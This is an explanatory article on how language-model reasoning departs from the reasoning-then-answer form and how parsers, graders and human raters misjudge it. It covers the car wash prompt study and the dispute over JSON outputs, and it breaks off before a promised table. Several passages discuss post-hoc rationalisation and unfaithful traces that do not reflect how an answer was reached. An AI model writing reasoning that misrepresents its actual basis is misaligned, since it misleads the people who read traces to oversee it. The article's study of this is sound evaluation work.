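# Format failures in the written reasoning of language models, and how they distort evaluation

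## What written reasoning should look like and how it is scored

A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes out on the way to an answer. Developers ask models for it because it raises accuracy on some kinds of problem, and people read it for signs of how a model got its answer. The reasoning is supposed to come before the answer, but models often depart from that form. Sometimes the answer comes first, sometimes the reasoning is a stock text with the question's details filled in, and sometimes the reasoning runs on so long that the answer never appears. These format failures can change the answer, or mislead the programs and people who score it even when the answer is unchanged.

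A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per token. To write, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. With the bar read as "given", the probability of a whole text is therefore

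P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each token depends only on the tokens before it. The model cannot change a token it has written, only add more. The software also cuts off any output that reaches a token limit, which is called truncation.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to reason this way by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Each example ended with an answer line such as "The answer is 9." A trace is the reasoning a model writes for one question.

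### Reasoning in the reply and in a thinking section

In those early experiments, the reasoning was part of the reply. Many current systems are reasoning models, trained to write a long thinking section before the visible reply. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, uses OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS to show that the thinking section is ordinary generated text between special marker tokens. When the model writes the opening marker, a program routes the text that follows into a separate stream.

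Reasoning counts toward the token limit like any other text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it can hit the limit before it starts the visible reply. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start out.

Outsiders often cannot read the reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for Claude's thinking feature, states that users never see the raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a different model. Anyone who scores the summary is therefore evaluating the second model's prose.

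A thinking section also changes what "answer first" means. If a reply opens with "15 dollars" after two pages of hidden working, the reasoning still came before the answer. Whether the answer came first depends on its position in the whole stream of tokens. That position needs some checking, since OpenAI's newer models can write visible text before and between stretches of thinking.

### The two orders as probabilities

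Let Q be the question, R the reasoning and A the answer.

- Reasoning-first: the model samples R from P(R | Q), then A from P(A | Q, R).
- Answer-first: the model samples A from P(A | Q), then R from P(R | Q, A).

In the reasoning-first order, the tokens of R are already in the text when the model computes its probabilities for A, so the model can use any intermediate result it has written down. In the answer-first order, the model has to produce A from Q alone, and the R that follows can explain or contradict A but cannot change it.

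The two products should be equal by the rules of probability, since both are ways of writing P(R, A | Q), but in real models they differ. To get P(A | Q) right directly, a model would in effect have to average over all the reasoning it might have written, using only the computation behind the first few tokens.

Wei and colleagues (2022) found that reasoning placed after the answer did about as well as no reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a standard left-to-right model, on three sets of maths and arithmetic problems, with the reasoning either before or after the answer. Putting the answer first reduced its accuracy by 22% to 67% in relative terms. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, lost at most 14%. Diffusion models draft all positions at once and settle the ones they are most confident about first, so LLaDA's reasoning could settle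 before its answer even when the answer came first in the text.

How much accuracy a model loses by answering before it reasons depends on the task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 110 papers and found that chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in maths and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without, so an answer-first reply to a question about a capital city probably loses nothing.

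Writing the reasoning R before the answer A allows R to shape A but does not guarantee that it will. A model may settle on its answer before it writes the first step (early commitment), which makes the trace post-hoc reasoning in support of that answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an explicit form of this, in which developers show a model the answer and have it write the reasoning, so that R comes from P(R | Q, A). They argue that other models trained on such traces pick up a linear, confident style that fails when they aren't given the answer. These traces may look no worse than others, so reading them is a poor way to catch the problem.

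### One question, five traces

Pens come in packs of 12 at 3 dollars a pack. What do 60 pens cost? A well-formed trace might run:

> Pens come in packs of 12, and 60 ÷ 12 = 5, so 60 pens is 5 packs. Each pack costs 3 dollars, and 5 × 3 = 15. The answer is 15.

An answer-first version has the same content in the other order:

> The answer is 15. Sixty pens make 5 packs of 12, and each pack costs 3 dollars.

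Template-filled reasoning has the look of a solution with the working missing:

> To solve this problem, we need to find the total cost. We know that pens come in packs of 12, that a pack costs 3 dollars and that we need 60 pens. Using this information, we can calculate the total. The answer is 15.

The same wording would carry 180 just as smoothly. A truncated trace stops before it gets to an answer:

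> We need to know how many packs make 60 pens. 12 × 5 = 60, so that is 5 packs. Let me double-check by counting up: 12, 24, 36, 48

The last one is correct and complete, but a strict parser will miss its answer:

> 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs, and 5 × 3 = 15. The answer is $15.

Written reasoning can be scored on whether the answer is right, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the reasoning produced the answer. The pens traces show that a trace can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The truncated trace is sound as far as it goes but has no answer. The answer-first trace has a right answer and a sound explanation, but the explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have produced it. The template-filled trace has a right answer but hardly any reasoning to judge.

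### Scoring the answer

The cheapest method is answer extraction followed by exact match. A program called a parser searches the reply for the answer, usually with a regular expression (a pattern of characters), and compares what it finds with a reference answer. It ignores the reasoning. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters*, a documentation page for a common evaluation program, gives a typical pattern, which matches the words "The answer is", a space, and then a number. "The answer is $15" and "The answer is fifteen dollars" both fail because the pattern needs a digit after the space. A full stop can also change what the parser extracts. One pattern on the page allows stops and commas inside a number and takes "15." from the well-formed trace, while another requires a digit at the end and takes "15".

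A looser rule takes the last number in the reply. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, has both kinds of rule in its scoring code for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its "flexible" rule would read the answer-first trace as 3 and the truncated one as 48. Its "strict" rule, the default, looks for four hash signs before the number, so all five traces score zero, including the well-formed one. The code also searches only the last 300 characters, on the assumption that answers come at the end, so the search would miss the answer in an answer-first reply with a longer explanation. Number formats in other languages can also cause errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser that treats every full stop as a decimal point, although German writers use it to separate thousands.

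Format failures can be frequent enough to change how models rank. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 tasks and told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. On open-form maths, the parser failed on more than 60% of the replies from Llama-3 70B, the largest of the four Llama-3 models they tested. The model's measured accuracy was 30.4 points too low, 29 of them because of parsing, and it dropped 13 places in the ranking. Truncation may explain some of this, since the limit was 2,048 tokens. On multiple-choice questions, the parser found Qwen-3 32B's answers nearly every time, but the comparison with the reference then failed, and the model fell about 18 places.

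Evaluators also have to decide how to score replies they can't parse. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, a 2025 benchmark paper, reports that its parser failed on 1.3% of a hand-checked sample of 500 replies, mostly because a reply gave contradictory answers or buried the answer in thousands of tokens. It excludes such replies when calculating accuracy. This hardly matters at 1.3%, but it does when failures are common. If a model gets 70 questions right and 10 wrong and runs out of tokens on 20, its accuracy is 70% if the cut-off replies count as wrong and 87.5% if they are excluded.

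A grader model avoids most of the problems with wording. It is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply is correct. The grader that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used for their reference labels agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Small graders can be much worse than a parser. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a Qwen-3 grader with 0.6 billion parameters matched the reference labels on 50.2% of replies, compared with 88.1% for the parser and 98.6% for a Qwen-3 grader with 14 billion parameters. Even a good grader, if it checks only the answer, will pass the template-filled trace as readily as the well-formed one.

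### Scoring the reasoning

Step-by-step scoring evaluates the trace itself. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the many criteria in use into four: groundedness (whether a step fits the facts in the question), validity (whether it contains an error), coherence (whether earlier steps supply what it needs), and utility (whether it helps to reach the right answer). The template-filled trace does well on groundedness and validity, since it repeats the question accurately and makes no false statement. It fails on coherence because no earlier step supplies its 15.

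Some measures of utility put a number on the help. One trains a model to predict the answer from the question alone and another to predict it from the question plus the step, then takes

log P(A | Q, step) − log P(A | Q)

If the step "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs" raises the probability of the answer 15 from a quarter to a half, it scores one bit. A step that only stated "15" would score higher, so a high score on this measure doesn't prove that the reasoning is good.

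The scorer is often a process reward model, trained to score each step, or a grader model with a rubric. The grader in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) receives the problem, the trace and the reference answer, and rates the trace from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality.

Estimates of how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning vary widely. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces with correct answers to GSM8K problems and found fault with two. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts the share at 55% on the same benchmark, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and different criteria, and the later one counts every trace below 0.8 on a numerical score as flawed. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a rate of 51.8% on olympiad problems.

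Human raters can look at everything on the page, and they mostly reward clarity. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a set of user studies from 2025, people rated how free the reasoning was of major gaps. Raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 3.33, and explanations written afterwards scored 4.26. The study labels this item "faithfulness", though readers can't tell which text had anything to do with the answer. Raters also tend to favor neat layout. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants preferred formats built around a plan or a breakdown into parts, but more structure did not consistently make them better at evaluating the reasoning.

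### Testing whether the reasoning produced the answer

Faithfulness here means the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer. (Some papers use the word for logical consistency with the question, which is closer to groundedness.) *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the main families of test. One changes the trace and checks how the answer responds. For example, a tester changes "5 packs" to "6 packs" in the well-formed trace, lets the model finish, and sees whether it now gives 18. Another plants a cue in the question, such as a user's hint at an answer, and checks whether the trace mentions the cue when the cue changes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead measures how the probability distribution over answers shifts when the model cannot attend to part of the text.

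None of these tests can show for certain whether a model used its trace. If the model still answers 15 after the change to "6 packs", it may have ignored the trace, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake. The pens question is also so easy that a capable model needs no working, so even an exemplary trace may have had no effect on the answer. The same can happen on hard problems if the model has memorized the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) looked at traces that jump to a correct answer without support, and made the models answer the same problems with no reasoning. In 83% of these cases, the right answer was still among the models' top candidates. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that every faithfulness metric is a proxy, because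 nobody has a ground truth for a model's underlying reasoning.

The table shows how each method would probably treat the five traces. The strict parser uses the "The answer is" pattern that requires a final digit, and the grader model is competent and checks only the answer.

| Trace | Strict parser | Last-number parser | Grader model | Step-by-step scoring | Faithfulness test | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
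| Well-formed | Right | Right | Right | High | Passes if the model used the steps | High |
| Answer-first | Right | Wrong (reads 3) | Right | High; most criteria ignore order | Fails: later text cannot affect the answer | Fairly high; the order is easy to overlook |
| Template-filled | Right | Right | Right | Low on coherence and utility | Probably fails | Mixed; the wording sounds competent |
| Truncated | No answer | Wrong (reads 48) | Wrong | High for the steps present | No answer to compare | Sound but unfinished |
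| Correct, with "$15" | No answer | Right | Right | High | Passes if the model used the steps | High |

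## Answering before reasoning: the car wash question

A person who wants to wash their car asks a language model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but in early 2026 several leading models answered "walk". The question started as a Mastodon post, with a distance of 50 metres. Its author had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four answered "walk". Answering correctly takes only one inference, so the question is a simple test of what happens when a model answers before writing that inference down.

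### Four steps before the answer

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times with each of six system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model ahead of the user's message. The model never gave the correct answer, to drive, when it had no system prompt or when the prompt only gave it the role of an expert advisor. Jo then added STAR, a job interview preparation framework, which had the model write out the Situation, the Task, the Action and the Result in that order. With this addition, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials.

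The Task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct replies, the model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong replies, it described the task in terms of the person. Once the words "get your car to the car wash" are in the text, they influence every later token and make "walk" an unlikely continuation.

Extra facts helped much less than the four steps. When Jo replaced the steps with a user profile that mentioned a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model got 6 out of 20 right. The profile contained the fact the model needed, but the model usually answered without using it.

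### The same steps in a product prompt

Jo works on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during live job interviews. Its system prompt includes the four steps, and the program once answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk". By March 2026 it was answering "walk" too, and its prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, with added instructions on style, word counts, exact numbers and answer formats.

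Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, compared this prompt with the 10-line prompt from the February study, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 60-line prompt has a slot for the user's background, which Jo filled with two profiles of experienced job candidates, one applying to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI.

| System prompt | Recommended driving | Stated that the car must be there |
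|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10 lines, repeat run | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 60 lines, Anthropic profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 60 lines, OpenAI profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The short prompt had no failures in 100 trials, so its true failure rate is probably below 3%. The long prompt's success rate is less certain because it had only 20 trials, but the gap between the two prompts is too large to be explained by chance.

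Jo attributes the result to the order of the output. The long prompt contains directives such as "Lead with specifics" and "Point first", which Jo argues push the model to state a conclusion before it works through the four steps. The steps then come too late to affect the answer.

### One reply with two answers

Jo illustrates this with a reply from a separate manual test, which used the 50-metre version of the question and was not one of the scored trials. The reply opens with "Short answer: Walk." and then goes through the four steps. The task is to get the car washed efficiently, the action is to walk over first to confirm and then drive the car there, and the result is that no fuel is wasted. The reply then adds that the user has to drive because the car needs washing, and it ends with "Drive your car to the wash."

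Jo calls the four steps in this reply post-hoc reasoning. That description fits the odd advice to walk over first, which lets the reply include both answers, but it doesn't fit the ending, because reasoning that only defended "walk" would not have finished by telling the user to drive. The steps seem to have led the model to the right answer after it had already written the wrong one.

A parser that takes the first "walk" or "drive" in this reply would mark it wrong, and one that takes the last would mark it right. A parser that searches for "The answer is" would find no answer.

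Jo had run into the same problem in February. The first version of the scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive" and marked any reply with both as ambiguous, which gave every prompt a score of 0%. The second version, which Jo used again in March, searches for phrases such as "should drive" and "recommend walking". When a reply contains phrases for both answers, those for one answer must outnumber those for the other by two to one. The manual reply has "drive" three times and "walk" twice, so applying that rule to the bare words would still leave it ambiguous. Bold type also caused errors because its asterisks broke up the phrases. Jo fixed this by having the program remove them.

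A grader model with "drive" as the reference answer would probably accept the reply because of its last line. If instructed to fail contradictory replies, it would probably reject this one. InterviewMate shows its text as the model writes it to people in the middle of an interview, so they see "Walk" first and may act on it without ever reading the last line. The same reply could therefore pass a benchmark and still mislead the user.

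### Order or prompt length

The scored trials don't look much like the manual reply, in which the model worked out that the car had to be there. With the Anthropic profile, it didn't say so in any of the 20 trials. If it had answered "walk" and then reasoned properly, at least a few of those replies should have said so. The model may have skipped the four steps, or it may have written them to support "walk". Jo doesn't report how many replies opened with a verdict, which would help to settle this.

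The results for the OpenAI profile are also hard to explain by the order of answer and reasoning alone. Seven replies stated the deciding fact, that the car must be at the car wash, but the program classified only two of them as recommending driving. The other five either recommended walking or gave an answer the program couldn't classify.

The two prompts differ in many ways besides order. The long one casts the model as a job candidate, and its word limits may leave little room for four steps. "Lead with specifics, not generalities" is an instruction to be concrete, and a model could follow it by opening with the situation. The two profiles had the same ordering instructions but produced different scores, a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

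Jo proposes a second explanation, "instruction dilution", in which the four steps compete with dozens of other instructions for the model's attention. Adding "give your answer first" to the 10-line prompt would test the effect of order alone, and removing the ordering instructions from the 60-line prompt would test the effect of length. Jo ran neither test, but suggests future work with prompts of 20 to 50 lines and with the four steps placed elsewhere in the prompt.

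Jo's study also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so the long prompt may have made the model worse at this question or may only have failed to improve it. The study covers one question and one family of models, with thinking turned off. Scoring by phrases is a smaller concern, since results of 0 and 100% leave little room for borderline cases. The study is good evidence that a method that works in a short prompt can fail in a product, but weak evidence that order is the reason.

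### Moving the reasoning behind the answer

Better evidence about order had been available since 2022, when Wei and colleagues investigated why chain of thought works. If the worked examples in the prompt simply help a model recall relevant knowledge, it shouldn't matter where the reasoning goes. To test this, they rewrote the examples to give the answer before the reasoning. Because the content stayed the same, length could not explain a difference in performance.

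The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Wei and colleagues measured for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

| Task | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | 50.2 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |

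LaMDA was poor at maths, so the gap on GSM8K is only about eight points. The letter and coin tasks show the effect more clearly. In the coin task, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, so guessing would score 50%. LaMDA did no better than that when it gave the answer first, but was almost always right when it reasoned first.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model only needed more tokens before its answer. When they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, accuracy on GSM8K was 6.4%, about the same as with no reasoning, which showed that the model needed the content of the steps.

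Models also answer early in ordinary chain-of-thought replies. For *MuSR*, a benchmark of long story problems, Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) read traces from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 15 problems. In what they call a large portion of the traces, the answer came before the reasoning and biased what followed. They also describe a subtler error, "silently" pre-committing, in which the model presents the relevant evidence for only one answer. They give no counts for either error, and 15 problems is a small sample.

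In MuSR's murder mysteries, the murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect has only two of the three, plus a suspicious detail that proves nothing. A trace that covers the evidence against only one suspect can therefore make a persuasive case against the wrong person. Its reasoning still comes before its answer, so checking the order of the text would not catch the problem. The text also can't prove that the model had settled on a suspect before it began to write, which is why other researchers look for early commitment by probing the model's internal activity.

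### A controlled test of order

Yu and colleagues tested Qwen and LLaDA with two short prompts that differ mainly in whether they ask for the answer or the reasoning first, a comparison that Jo's study lacks. Software often requires the answer first, for instance when a JSON format lists the answer field before the reasoning field.

One of their three question sets is ReasonOrderQA, a benchmark of 1,000 problems they built for the purpose. In each problem, the model has to calculate the value of a formula from a few numbers hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler text, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7". In the reasoning-first version, the model lists the numbers, explains the calculation and then gives the result. In the answer-first version, it has to give the result before listing the numbers.

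Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, scored 91.8% when the reasoning came first and 29.4% when the answer had to come first. The diffusion model LLaDA fell only from 69.0% to 57.3%. LLaDA did much better than Qwen with the answer first, but a developer who can choose the order would do best with Qwen and the reasoning first.

LLaDA's loss here is 17% in relative terms, which is more than the maximum of 14% that Yu and colleagues give in their abstract and the 4% in their conclusion. Some of their percentages may be differences in points, since LLaDA lost 11.7 points on this benchmark. Qwen's loss is large on either measure, at 62 points or 68%.

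LLaDA does better because it first fills in the tokens it can predict with the most confidence, wherever they are in the text. Here it filled 256 positions, one per step, and each new prediction could use any token already filled in. A number copied from the passage is easy to predict, so LLaDA fills it in early and leaves the result of a hard calculation blank for longer.

Yu and colleagues recorded the average step at which the whole answer had settled:

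| Formula | Most confident token first | Forced left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

The right-hand column shows results for the same model when Yu and colleagues forced it to settle its tokens from left to right. Its answers then settled early regardless of the formula's difficulty, and its answer-first accuracy fell from 57.3% to 47.2%. The model, the questions and the requested format were the same, so the drop must come from the order in which the tokens settled. This is the strongest evidence here that early commitment itself lowers accuracy.

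Waiting does not always help. LLaDA solved only 1 of the 109 hardest problems, even though it left the answer until step 203 on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic was too hard for it. Waiting did help with (X + Y) × Z, where accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end.

With X + Y − Z, accuracy reached about 55% by step 20 and then stopped improving. Finding the numbers and combining them are about equally easy here, so confidence is a poor guide to which should settle first.

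The advantage also weakens as the output gets longer. LLaDA identified the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps when it had 64 positions to fill, but with 256 it needed 20 to 87 and was less accurate. The length has to be set in advance, so a problem that needs long reasoning has to be run at the lengths where LLaDA is worst at putting its reasoning in order.

The token limits, 256 for LLaDA and 512 for Qwen, may also have affected the comparison between models. On long maths problems, such limits can cut off a reasoning-first reply before it reaches the answer, while an answer-first reply has already given it. This would make answering first look less harmful to accuracy than it is.

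Diffusion models can still show the effect. Yu and colleagues also tested Dream, a diffusion model derived from a left-to-right model, and report a drop of 46% on GSM8K when the answer came first. They suggest that Dream inherited its sensitivity to order from the left-to-right model.

### When deciding first works better

On some tasks, models do better if they answer before reasoning. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose an action for a car or a robot from camera images. They compared "think-then-act", where the model writes its reasoning before the action, with "decide-then-explain", where it writes the action first.

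In one task, the model had to navigate underground car parks, for example by following exit signs. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false decisions, was 72.14 with the reasoning first, 73.49 with no reasoning and 74.50 with the decision first. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a different model succeeded 67.1% of the time with the reasoning first, 62.0% with no reasoning and 69.2% with the decision first.

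These comparisons are weakened by the fact that the two orders also involved different training. The driving data are also private, so outsiders can't repeat that part. Lin and colleagues announce a test in which a model trained to think first must decide first, but they report no figures for it.

Some evidence does come from single models. One driving model, trained on an even mix of both orders, scored 71.71 when its reasoning came first and 74.04 when its decision came first. Two general video models with no extra training also scored 1 to 4 points higher on each of three benchmarks when the prompt asked for the answer first.

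A likely reason is that the image already contains most of what the model needs. A driving decision such as "turn right" may only require reading a sign correctly, and writing a trace adds a chance of error. The trace also strongly affected the action. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with a fixed text that always concluded "turn right", the F1 score fell from 72.14 to 11.84.

Whether thinking first helps depends on the quality of the reasoning and the ability of the model. With shorter traces that kept to the relevant details, thinking first scored 73.85, slightly better than no reasoning. Thinking first also raised the score of an earlier, weaker version of the driving model from 63.73 to 68.89.

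Deciding first is also faster. A navigation decision takes 3 tokens and the reasoning about 130, so the software can stop the model after the decision and get its answer about 44 times sooner. Truncating the output after the decision removes only the explanation.

### Answer-first replies after a thinking section

The car wash trials all ran without a thinking section. Jo set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and on Sonnet 4.6 that setting turns thinking off. Many people now use models with thinking on, and the order of the visible reply should then matter much less. If T is the thinking section, the model produces its text in three stages:

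- It samples T from P(T | Q).
- It samples the answer A from P(A | Q, T).
- It samples the visible explanation R from P(R | Q, T, A).

If the model has already written in T that the car must be at the car wash, it can open its reply with "Short answer: Drive" without losing accuracy, and the user gets the conclusion right away. An instruction to put the point first would then affect only style.

This follows from how the models generate text, but none of these studies tests it. LaMDA and Qwen2.5-7B write no separate thinking section, and Jo's trials excluded thinking. A direct test would run the 60-line prompt with thinking on and off and compare the scores.

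Thinking might not always solve the problem. Some systems adjust the amount of thinking to the question, and a question that looks this easy may get little or none. The model could also open its thinking section with "walk" and spend the rest of it defending that answer. A user who sees only the reply, or a summary of the thinking, might not be able to tell that either had happened.

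## Reasoning inside JSON: the dispute over Let Me Speak Freely

A program that uses a model's answer has to find it in the reply, so developers often ask for replies in a fixed format such as JSON. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether this makes models reason worse. Their results depend heavily on what the format requires and in what order, and on the parser that reads the replies.

### How a schema sets the order of the output

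JSON is a text format that stores values under names. Each name and its value make up a field. A reply to the pens question might look like this:

> {"reasoning": "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs, and 5 × 3 = 15.", "answer": 15}

A schema is a description of the fields a reply must have. Swapping the two fields gives:

> {"answer": 15, "reasoning": "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs, and 5 × 3 = 15."}

A program that looks up "answer" gets 15 from either version, so a developer may never think about the order. But a model that writes from left to right gives its answer before its reasoning in the second version.

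The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt. JSON mode, a setting that several companies offer, ensures that the reply is valid JSON but not that it has particular fields. OpenAI's newer Structured Outputs feature makes the reply follow a schema, and according to OpenAI's guide, the fields come out in the schema's order. The guide's maths example puts the steps before the final answer. Another option is function calling, in which the model fills in the inputs of a function that the developer's program can run.

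Structured Outputs relies partly on constrained decoding. At each position, the software works out which tokens the schema allows, rules out the rest and rescales what remains. For an allowed token,

P(token | text so far, schema) = P(token | text so far) ÷ total probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose the schema puts the answer field first and allows only a number there. If the model gives "Let" a probability of 0.90, "15" a probability of 0.06 and "180" a probability of 0.04, the software removes "Let" and divides the other two by 0.10, which leaves 0.60 for "15" and 0.40 for "180". Without this constraint, the model would most likely have started with some working, but now it has to answer first.

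### The claim that formats harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of getting an answer from a model, from strictest to loosest: JSON mode, a prompt that asks for a given schema, a two-step method in which the model answers in plain language and then converts its answer to the required format, and plain language alone. The study tested five main models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine variants of each prompt. It concluded that format restrictions significantly reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally do more harm.

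JSON mode produced the most striking results. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and on the last-letter task, which here uses four names instead of two words.

| Model | GSM8K, plain language | GSM8K, JSON mode | Last letters, plain language | Last letters, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.7 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 7.6 |

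On the letter task, Tam and colleagues found that 100% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode replies put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Answer-first replies would be expected to score near zero, since LaMDA scored zero on the easier version of this task. They give the count only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they blame the order of the fields for JSON mode's large losses on reasoning tasks in general. The most striking numbers in the paper are therefore evidence about field order, and only weak evidence about JSON itself.

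The prompts that specified a schema are a better test, because they put the reasoning before the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo still fell from 76.6% to 49.3% on GSM8K, with almost no parsing errors, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's score did not fall. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but the parser could not read 60% of its JSON replies, so much of that drop may be unrelated to reasoning. With prompts that requested JSON but gave no schema, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 74.7%, close to their results in plain language.

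JSON mode often helped on classification tasks. Gemini's accuracy at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases rose from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors in selecting one.

### The rebuttal

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, which sells structured generation (its term for constrained decoding). The company has a commercial interest in the result, but Kurt published notebooks that let others repeat the tests.

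Kurt mainly objects that Tam and colleagues used different prompts for the formats they compared. A recorded JSON-mode prompt given to LLaMA-3-8B for the letter task includes the instruction "You must use the tool", but it doesn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields.

Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on the same model. For the letter task, the new prompt included a worked example and described the schema, which put the reasoning before the answer. Constrained decoding then limited the reasoning to 250 characters and the answer to four capital letters. With constrained decoding, accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.78 on GSM8K, from 0.73 to 0.77 on the letter task, and from 0.41 to 0.44 on Shuffled Objects, which asks who holds what after a series of swaps.

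Kurt calls this an improvement across the board, which is too strong. The letter task has 150 questions, so a gap of four points is six questions, and the gap on GSM8K is even smaller. But the results do show that constrained decoding did not visibly harm this model's performance when the prompt was adequate.

These comparisons don't show that asking for JSON is harmless. On the letter task and GSM8K, the prompts for both conditions asked for JSON, and only one condition enforced it, so any harm from the request itself would have lowered both scores equally.

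### One set of outputs, three scores

Kurt also examined how Tam and colleagues extracted the final answers. They used Claude 3 Haiku instead of a regular expression and called this a "perfect text parser". Kurt used other parsers to rescore LLaMA-3-8B's recorded plain-language replies to one version of the letter prompt.

The prompt asked for replies ending in "The final answer is" followed by the answer. Kurt's strict parser matched only "answer is" followed by a space and four letters in a row. It missed answers with hyphens between the letters, such as "e-S-S-E", or a stray space, such as "AAA R", and answers in quotation marks or after a colon.

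Kurt then wrote four more patterns to cover these cases and a different closing phrase. The same outputs now had three scores:

| Parser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 |
| Strict pattern plus the four others | 0.61 |

The model's reasoning was identical in all three cases, so the parser caused the whole difference of 26 points, or about 39 questions. Claude 3 Haiku was an imperfect parser, scoring four points below the flexible patterns. But Kurt wrote those patterns after reading the replies they had to match, so they might miss other wordings in a new set.

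Much of the trouble came from the worked example in the original prompt, which used two names although every question had four. When Kurt corrected the example and reran the model, it scored 0.65 with the strict parser and 0.66 with the flexible one. The correction almost closed the gap between the parsers, probably because the model copied the example's layout.

The fair choice of parser depends on the purpose of the test. A model that writes "e-S-S-E" has solved the puzzle, so a study of reasoning should count it. But a program that requires four letters would fail on that reply, and constrained decoding is meant to prevent such failures. Tam and colleagues chose the lenient option, which helped plain language most. In their check on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain-language score was 43.7% with a strict pattern and 75.5% with Claude as the parser.

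The parser can't explain the collapse in JSON mode, though. LLaMA-3-8B averaged 7.6% on the letter task in that mode, far below even the strict score of 35%.

### Castillo's replications

Castillo, a developer, repeated both sides' tests in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024). For the unconstrained condition, Castillo rewrote the GSM8K and letter prompts to ask for ordinary text, so that the comparison included any accuracy lost by asking for JSON. LLaMA-3-8B still did about as well with structured output as without it, which supports Kurt. On GSM8K it scored 79.5% with structured output and 80.0% without, and on the letter task it scored 78% with and 74% without.

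GPT-4o-mini gave a different result. Its scores on GSM8K and the letter task were similar in every format, but on Shuffled Objects plain text was clearly better:

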